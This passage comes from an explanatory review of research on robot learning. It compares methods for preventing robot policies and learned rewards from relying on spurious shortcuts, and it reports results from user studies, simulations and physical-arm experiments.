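The algorithm also learns from the features she doesn't mention. Suppose she prefers the large red box to the small blue one and mentions only size. The algorithm infers that colour didn't matter, swaps the colours and adds a new comparison in which the large blue box beats the small red one. A reward that depends only on colour can't fit both comparisons, so the addition counters that shortcut. If she leaves $k$ features unmentioned, there are up to $2^k - 1$ such swaps. With six features and one reason, a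 single answer can produce 31 extra comparisons.

However, she may have left out something she cares about. If one cup tilted slightly and she talked only about the laptop, the algorithm would infer that she didn't mind the tilt. ASQ, by contrast, treats inattention as a reason to ask. The method limits the damage by swapping only the values that occur in the two examples. If both cups were upright, swapping their tilts changes nothing, so her failure to mention tilt does no harm.

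The experiments used choices between flights and a mushroom-picking game, not robots. In the game, 36 people in three groups of twelve answered 30 questions each. The method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only a few features mattered. People who answered questions about every feature took significantly longer than people who only compared examples (p = 0.03), and they found the task more frustrating. Those who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, which is surprising because they had strictly more to do. Each group had different people, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Participants received the reward function to follow, so they didn't have to work out their own reasons.

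Swapping features is easy when an example is a list of attributes, but with a video of a robot it requires an image editor or a simulator. Hwang and colleagues adapted the approach by giving each reason a separate score, without generating swapped examples, so their comparison isn't a fair test of the original method. On their image tasks, the adapted version reached 80.7% on picking and 83.3% on pulling after the colour swap, compared with 96.0% and 98.0% for ReCouPLe.

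### Marking the objects that matter

Some things are easier to point at than to describe. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach small printed markers to the relevant objects before they demonstrate a task. They also say what they are doing as they demonstrate, for example "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the markers, and a vision model finds the objects that the person mentions.

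The robot then learns in two phases. In the first, the algorithm blacks out everything in the main camera images except the marked or mentioned objects. A network learns to extract features from these masked images, and some of those features must reproduce the markers' positions. A policy learns to predict the person's actions from the features. In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or spoken prompts. The algorithm also paints over the markers in the recorded images, since the robot might otherwise depend on them.

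The second phase could reintroduce a shortcut. If a bowl always stood next to the cup, the new network could locate the cup from the bowl's position and still produce the right features on all the training images. The researchers can add images of other arrangements, in which people mark the objects but don't demonstrate the task. These images take less work than new demonstrations, and they can break the correlation if some of them show the bowl away from the cup.

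Dai and colleagues built spurious correlations into the training demonstrations for four tasks on a physical arm. For example, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a tomato can was always present when it had to stir vegetables. They trained the policies on 10 or 20 expert demonstrations and placed the irrelevant objects at random in the tests. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than either alternative on all four tasks. One alternative received outlines of the relevant objects but also used the whole image, and it succeeded in less than 15% of trials on every task. It did poorly partly because it had to find the objects while the robot was moving, which often failed once the gripper touched them.

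In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers. Each person gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and about eleven without. The researchers then trained policies on seven minutes of pooled data from each condition, which came to 13 demonstrations with markers and speech and 15 without.

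| | With markers and speech | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | Over 77% | About 40% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 15% | 48% |

Each figure comes from 27 trials, with nine test scenarios for each of three training runs. Participants rated the markers and prompts as intuitive and easy to combine with teaching, though eight of the ten had interacted with robots before. The study shows that spending a few seconds marking objects can help more than giving two extra demonstrations. It provides less evidence about shortcuts, because the clutter was placed at random during training instead of in a fixed position relative to the cup or machine.

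A marker on the laptop shows that the laptop matters, but not whether the robot should avoid it, approach it or respond to its screen. The demonstrations still have to convey that. If the person forgets to mark a vase beside the laptop, the algorithm removes the vase from the policy's training images, and the robot may knock it over even though it follows her explanation faithfully.

### Letting a language model guess

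A language model can suggest relevant features without extra effort from the person. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ALGAE, which starts with a single reward feature, distance to the goal, and learns a reward from the demonstrations. It computes the best path under that reward, then gives GPT-4o this path, a person's demonstration and a description of the scene. GPT-4o outputs one feature that could explain the difference between the path and the demonstration, with code to compute it. ALGAE adds the feature to its list, learns new weights and repeats until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

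For the coffee arm, the first path might run straight over the laptop while the demonstration curves around it. "Distance to the laptop" is a natural explanation for the difference. The demonstrations still determine that feature's weight, which may be positive or negative, so ALGAE can in principle learn that someone wants the coffee close to the laptop.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm after moving the relevant object or the person in the scene to a new place. In the table, a score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

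| What the robot had to learn | ALGAE | Features and weights from GPT-4o alone | Raw coordinates | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Stay close to the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Avoid the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A reward learned from raw coordinates did no better than a random path once the laptop had moved. ALGAE did very well on the laptop test but no better than GPT-4o alone at avoiding the person. The laptop test was also fairly easy, because the prompt gave the positions of only two objects, the laptop and the person, and asked for a feature based on visible objects. ALGAE again beat GPT-4o alone on a four-legged robot with an arm in a more cluttered room, using three demonstrations per task.

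ALGAE compared the two paths to determine when to stop, using the true list of relevant features, which a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. That would add to the person's effort, and Merker and colleagues found that people who watch a robot often misidentify what it has failed to learn.

Later systems give the language model more limited roles. *Masked IRL* (2025) starts from a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". If the instruction is ambiguous, the system first uses the demonstration to clarify it. GPT-4o then marks each number in the robot's description of the scene as relevant or irrelevant. In the laptop example, it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant. The reward model still receives the other numbers, but training penalises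 it if its output changes when they do. In ASQ, the language model only filters the list of features that the robot might ask about.

### When common sense is wrong for this person

Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only if the language model's predictions match the desired behaviour. A better model may predict more accurately what people typically want, but the person teaching the robot may be unusual. Suppose she steers the cup around an uncapped marker pen lying beside the laptop. Most people would care more about the laptop, so the model outputs "distance to the laptop", which is a spurious feature here. The resulting path matches her demonstration closely, and she has no reason to object until somebody moves the pen.

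How quickly she can correct this depends on how the robot uses the guess. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the laptop. In the earlier example of two competing rewards, each scene that separated them changed the odds by a factor of 7.4. At that rate, one scene with the pen and laptop apart would lower the odds to about 2.6 to 1, and a second would bring them to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the pen. If the language model has instead removed the pen from the list, the pen's probability is zero, and no number of scenes can raise it.

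ASQ's filter is of this second kind. In the experiments with irrelevant objects, the list included a marker, and the simulated person did not care about it. If a real person did care about the marker and the filter dropped it, the robot would never ask about it. *Masked IRL* has a similar weakness, since a wrong mask trains the reward to ignore something that matters. A safer design would let the language model decide which features to ask about first, without ruling any out.

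### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What the person adds | What has to be true | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ | A few more demonstrations, after a question | Neglected features vary more than attended ones | 12 people, physical arm |
| Altered scenes | One demonstration and a yes or no | The system can edit the concept that caused the failure | Users of simulated tasks |
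| ReCouPLe | A short reason for some comparisons | The reasons are true and recur alongside different companions | None |
| Feature-level preferences | Several answers and a description per comparison | Features she doesn't mention are irrelevant | 36 people, mushroom game |
| CIVIL | Markers and spoken prompts | She marks or mentions every relevant object | 10 people, physical arm |
| ALGAE | Nothing beyond the demonstrations | The language model's expectations fit her | No user study |

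Effort can't be compared directly between rows because the studies used different tasks and measured different things. A demonstration in the study by Merker and colleagues took about 16 seconds, roughly as long as attaching the markers in CIVIL. Giving a reason takes less time than either, but ReCouPLe needed hundreds of comparisons per task.

The methods also suit different kinds of ambiguity. ASQ is appropriate when the person may have been distracted. If the laptop and the table edge always occurred together, the person needs to identify the laptop with a reason or a marker, or alter the scene to separate the two. A preference about the arm's speed or the cup's tilt is hard to convey with a marker but easy to put into words.

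Merker and colleagues suggest an easier first step for ASQ, in which the robot names the features it is uncertain about and asks whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations. The person could dismiss an irrelevant feature with one word. Asking would also help check a language model's guesses. If the robot asked "Are you avoiding the laptop?", the person with the marker pen could say no before it learned the wrong reason.

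## Can changes to the data or the training remove a shortcut?

Some shortcuts are wrong for every user, such as choosing a task by the camera angle, so designers can try to remove them before anyone uses the robot. They can change which demonstrations people record, edit existing recordings, remove an input, change the training objective, or adjust the policy's actions while it runs.

### Recording a third object from both cameras

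Based on their theory of fragmented datasets, Xing and colleagues advise laboratories to vary objects, instructions, cameras and backgrounds independently within each dataset. Across datasets, they advise sharing the most important factors and holding the less important ones constant.

Xing and colleagues tried this on the physical arm that had learned to pick the tissue bag or the snack bag depending on which camera was used. They added demonstrations of putting paper in a basket, filmed from both cameras. After fine-tuning on the larger dataset, $\pi_0$'s average shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and its success rate with swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%.

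The new demonstrations did not remove the original correlation, because the tissue bag still appeared only with the left camera. If 20 new recordings came from each camera, the normalised mutual information between camera and task would fall only from 1 to 0.4. A policy could have fitted all the data by using the instruction to recognise the paper task and the camera to choose between the bags. The trained policy seems to have learned to use the instruction for all three tasks. If this holds more widely, laboratories won't need to film every task from every angle, but the evidence comes from one robot arm and three objects.

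Keeping a factor constant also works. If the camera never moves, for example, its position can't indicate the task. Xing and colleagues point out that $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment in favour of data that fixed some factors and varied others. But a policy with good pretraining data can still learn a shortcut from narrow fine-tuning, as $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures in Gerigk and colleagues' crossed tests show.

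### Editing existing recordings

Xing and colleagues also tested whether edited images could replace new demonstrations. They used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a view of a scene from a new angle, to produce a right-camera version of every left-camera image and vice versa. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15, and success with swapped pairings rose from 20% to 55%. The improvement was smaller than the one from the paper task, but it required no new recordings.

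Other experiments swapped the pictures of the objects between scenes. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical arm. In the simulator, where policies had picked up a coke can instead of a spoon, it fell from 1.0 to 0.68, so the shortcut still dominated. The researchers focused on the shortcut score instead of task success because it is hard to cut out and paste objects precisely. A policy could also lose the shortcut and still perform badly, since a grasp recorded for a banana may not suit a watermelon pasted in its place.

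### How much synthetic data is too much?

Tong and colleagues generate whole videos from multi-camera recordings. Their system changes the background or lighting in one frame of a recording, then produces a new video that matches the style of the edited frame and follows the outlines of the original. They trained $\pi_0$ on cloth folding, using 200 real recordings and varying amounts of synthetic video, and measured how far its predicted actions were from the recorded ones.

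| Real to synthetic | Error in familiar scenes | Error in changed scenes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 | 0 |
| 1:1 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 56.4 |
| 1:2 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 60.3 |
| 1:3 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 | 36.6 |
| 1:4 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 | 53.9 |
| 1:5 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 41.5 |

The robustness score is the percentage reduction in error in changed scenes, divided by the factor by which error grew in familiar ones. At 1:2, error fell by about 98.6% in changed scenes and grew by a factor of about 1.6 in familiar ones, which gives a score of roughly 60.

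Tong and colleagues interpret the drop at 1:3 as the point where synthetic data starts to corrupt the training signal. The recovery at 1:4 is hard to reconcile with that, because a larger share of flawed videos should do more damage. They don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, each of which took about 50 hours on eight H100 GPUs, so one bad run could explain the drop. The harm is clearer in familiar scenes, where any amount of synthetic data raised the error, which had more than doubled at 1:5.

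To choose a ratio before training, they compute features of the mixed dataset, find the direction in which the features vary most, and divide the mean along that direction by the standard deviation. This number does not always track robustness. It was 0.142 with no synthetic data, where the robustness score was 0, and 0.145 at 1:5, where the score was 41.5. Its highest value, at 1:1, and its lowest, at 1:3, look more promising.

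Compared with training on real data alone, the mixture their method selected raised $\pi_0$'s success rate at picking up a toy with a physical robot from 5% to 85% in front of a new background, and from 40% to 70% in the familiar setting. This comparison, with 20 trials per condition, shows that the synthetic videos helped, but it doesn't show whether the choice of ratio did. Tong and colleagues warn that flaws in generated videos can introduce new spurious correlations. For instance, if the generator always blurred the gripper just before a grasp, the policy could learn to close the gripper whenever the image blurs.

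### Taking away an input

If a policy relies too heavily on one input, the designer can remove that input. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) does this with proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints and hand. A policy that receives these measurements can memorise which movement followed each arm position in training and repeat it when the object is somewhere else. Removing them raised average success on physical robots from 0% to 85% when the height changed and from 6% to 64% when the horizontal position changed. The policy could work without them because it output movements relative to the hand's current position, and two wide-angle wrist cameras captured everything the task required.

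Removing an input to prevent a shortcut can hurt the policy on other tasks that need that input. Suppose a designer hides colour from a policy because cup colour has become a shortcut. If another task is to put red cups on the left shelf and blue ones on the right, the policy can only guess and will be right half the time. Gerigk and colleagues object to removing inputs permanently for this reason, and mention a more selective method, AC-VLA, which removes the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

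A designer can also hide part of each image. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the regions that aren't salient. This could hide a misleading tablecloth, but the colour of the cup would stay visible. Degrading the inputs at random seems to do little. In *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), training with noise and dropout raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on a physical pick-and-place task only from 42% to 44%.

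### Making the image a less convenient guide to the task

Gerigk and colleagues' own remedy, task scrubbing, keeps the whole image. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the policy's image features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make the classifier fail. The features that identify the task therefore keep changing, which makes the instruction a more dependable guide.

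A weight $w$ sets the strength of this pressure. Suppose strengthening one image feature would reduce the policy's action error by 0.3 and the classifier's error by 0.5. The net benefit is then $0.3 - 0.5w$. With $w = 0.5$, this is 0.05, so training still strengthens the feature slightly. With $w = 1$, it is −0.2, so training weakens the feature.

The researchers tested scrubbing on the simulated bowl tasks where each task had its own camera angle. The figures from before and after scrubbing are averages over three training runs.

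| Policy | Success with crossed pairings | Shortcuts with crossed pairings | Success with trained pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

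The average for $\pi_{0.5}$ hides a difference between runs. Scrubbing worked in two of the three, but in the other the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Without scrubbing, SmolVLA-V1 never succeeded on the physical robot when cup colour and background contradicted the instruction. Scrubbing raised its success in those trials to 100%, with one training run per condition.

Scrubbing can also damage performance with the trained pairings. In the simulator with coloured backgrounds, it lowered the success rate on those pairings from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM and from 97% to 57% for $\pi_{0.5}$. One possible reason is that the classifier can use any visual feature that identifies the task, including features the policy needs. If one task's scenes contain only a cup and another's only an apple, scrubbing discourages the policy from distinguishing cups from apples. Scrubbing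 doesn't erase all the task information, since probes could still identify the task from the image features after training. The researchers tested only two tasks at a time, so we don't know how scrubbing would affect a policy that has learned hundreds.

The designer only has to label the tasks, not list the visual cues to remove. However, Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ for each model partly by its success with crossed pairings, and they have no reliable way to choose it from the trained pairings alone. In practice, a designer would need a crossed test, and would have to suspect a particular cue to build one.

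### Training on a future without visual style

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes what the policy learns to predict. Its method, DILL, starts by training two video encoders, networks that turn a short clip into a list of numbers. The task encoder learns to produce similar lists for versions of the same clip that differ in viewpoint, background, camera settings or image quality. The style encoder learns to produce similar lists for different clips that have undergone the same visual changes. Training also penalizes information shared between the two lists.

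For each clip, the task encoder's loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}},$$

where $s^+$ is the clip's similarity to its altered copy, the $s_k$ are its similarities to all the candidate clips, including that copy, and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, the similarity to the copy is 0.9, and the similarities to two other clips are 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is 0.41. If the encoder mostly recorded the camera angle, the clip might have a similarity of 0.3 to its copy and 0.9 to another clip from the same angle. The loss would then be 1.61, so training pushes the encoder away from recording the angle.

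The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's list for the next few frames, using the current image and the instruction. It chooses its action from this prediction and a representation of the present. Training discourages that representation from sharing information with the style list. The encoders aren't needed after training.

Kim and colleagues tested for shortcuts by training policies on two groups of LIBERO tasks, one filmed from the left and one from the right, and then swapping the views.

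| What the policy learned to predict | Success with swapped views | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0% | 0.73 |
| Actions and an ordinary representation of the future | 0% | 0.65 |
| Actions and a style-free future | 44% | 0.06 |
| The same, with style also discouraged in the present | 58% | 0.05 |

Predicting the future hardly helped until the researchers removed style from what the policy had to predict. On a physical robot, DILL raised the success rate with swapped pairings from 29.7% to 80.2% and cut the shortcut rate from 47.2% to zero. A version that predicted the style-free present did just as well, with 83.3% success and no shortcuts. Removing style therefore seems to matter much more for this problem than predicting the future.

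On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% across changes in camera, lighting, background and image noise, 11.4 percentage points above the best competing policy, OpenVLA-OFT. The comparison covered only policies without a wrist camera. Most of the advantage came from camera changes, where DILL scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 10.4%. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%), with new lighting, and on the unaltered tasks (95.3% against 81.6%). A designer who expects the camera to stay in place might reasonably prefer OpenVLA-OFT.

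The four kinds of change also closely resemble the ones Kim and colleagues used to train the encoders, so good performance on LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that DILL would handle a change its designers hadn't thought of. Training on altered data doesn't explain the whole result, though, because a policy trained on the same data without DILL's objectives averaged only 38.2%.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

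Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose a familiar cup is 10 cm to the right, and the robot is told to take one 10 cm to the left. Without the instruction, the policy moves 10 cm right. With it, the policy moves 4 cm right, so the instruction has too little effect. With $\omega = 1.5$, the movement is $10 + 1.5 \times (4 - 10) = 1$, still slightly to the right. With $\omega = 3$ it is −8, or 8 cm to the left, which is close to the correct cup. With $\omega = 4$ it is −14, which overshoots. Similarly, in Fang and colleagues' experiments, strong guidance reduced shortcuts but made the robot's movements less accurate.

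The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with an empty instruction or from a second policy trained on images alone. On the benchmark of new tasks in familiar scenes, without guidance, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 13.2% of the instructed tasks. It completed 16.8% with guidance from the empty instruction and 21.7% with guidance from the image-only policy. It completed the old training task instead in 60.9%, 43.5% and 36.2% of episodes, respectively. Guidance was therefore better at preventing the old task than at producing the instructed one, and the researchers note that it can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

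Guidance increased the time to compute a series of actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the second policy nearly doubled the memory required. On four tasks with a physical arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 8 of 40 trials after one demonstration of each task, and in 20 of 40 with guidance. With two demonstrations of each task and no guidance, it succeeded in 22 of 40, so in this small test guidance helped about as much as one extra demonstration per task.

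The method assumes that giving the instruction more influence is always better. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an instruction can trigger a shortcut. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of six VLAs nearly always went to where the requested object had stood in training, and the sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did. In other tests, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ went to the training location of whichever object the instruction named, so they seemed to have associated the object's name with a location.

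Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction reaches $\pi_{0.5}$'s actions. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. It reached the object in none when the image features could not draw on the instruction, and in 64 when the action-producing part could not draw directly on the instruction. The policy can therefore locate the moved object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the old place instead.

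When an instruction pulls the arm both towards the object and towards the object's old place, guidance with a single scale amplifies both pulls. If their strengths are 1 and 3, multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 and 4.5, so the pull towards the old place is still stronger. Zhang and colleagues' alternative estimates the two pulls separately, strengthens the first and subtracts the second. On one set of tasks with moved objects, it raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, with little loss on the original tasks.

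### Does removing one shortcut create another?

A common objection is that a remedy removes only the correlations its designer thought of, and that the policy may then rely more on a different one. The most direct evidence from robots comes from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ for a physical pick-and-place task and made three separate changes to the training data. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and added relabelled pieces of random and failed movements. They then measured how often a distractor diverted the arm and how often the arm lifted after the gripper closed on nothing.

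| Change to the training data | Diverted by a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp | Success on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 82% | 42% |
| Distractors | 36% | 80% | 52% |
| Detailed instructions | 62% | 78% | 54% |
| Random and failed movements | 64% | 44% | 56% |
| All three | 20% | 24% | 84% |

To measure the use of language and the other inputs without running the robot, Liu and colleagues combine two quantities. $R$ is how much the policy's action changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. $S$ is how much of the required change it makes after an edit that should matter, such as naming another object. The score is

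$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores the instruction has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero even though paraphrases don't affect it. Detailed instructions raised the language score from 0.24 to 0.47, while the other two changes left it at 0.26 and 0.27.

These results support half of the objection. Each change mostly fixed the problem it was designed for and left the others nearly unchanged, but none made another measured shortcut worse. Each failure rate comes from 50 trials and is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. The policy could also have started relying on a shortcut that nobody measured.

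*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such shifts. It analyses a simple linear classifier whose designer removes some shortcuts and leaves others. Removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group of examples, but it can lower accuracy on particular groups. Suppose a policy gives the instruction a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and the cup's colour 1. Misleading cues are subtracted, and the policy does the right task if the total is positive. If only the colour is misleading, the total is $2 + 1.5 - 1 = 2.5$, and the policy does the right task. If training with varied backgrounds then removes the weight on the background but raises the weight on colour to 2.5, the total becomes $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the policy does the wrong task. In the worst case, when both the background and the colour are misleading, the total is −0.5 before and after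 this training.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks that classify images, but didn't test robots. The analysis also covers edits that accidentally change the feature that matters. With noise-free training data, accepting one such edit can make the linear classifier ignore that feature altogether. This is a concern for automatic editing of robot videos, which might slightly alter an object while replacing the background.

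DILL's results are weak evidence against the objection. On the physical robot, Kim and colleagues tested shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which they had used to train the encoders. DILL's success rate was 82.0%, compared with 64.0% for the policy trained only on actions. But these changes weren't correlated with particular tasks during training, so the test measured resistance to unfamiliar images, not whether the policy had switched to another shortcut. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DILL doesn't cover non-visual cues, such as the objects' layout or the demonstrator's habits.

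Scrubbing and guidance don't need a list of cues because they assume that the instruction should decide the task. This doesn't help in the laptop example, because an instruction to carry the coffee to the shelf doesn't mention the laptop or the table edge, so a policy can follow it perfectly and still avoid the wrong one.
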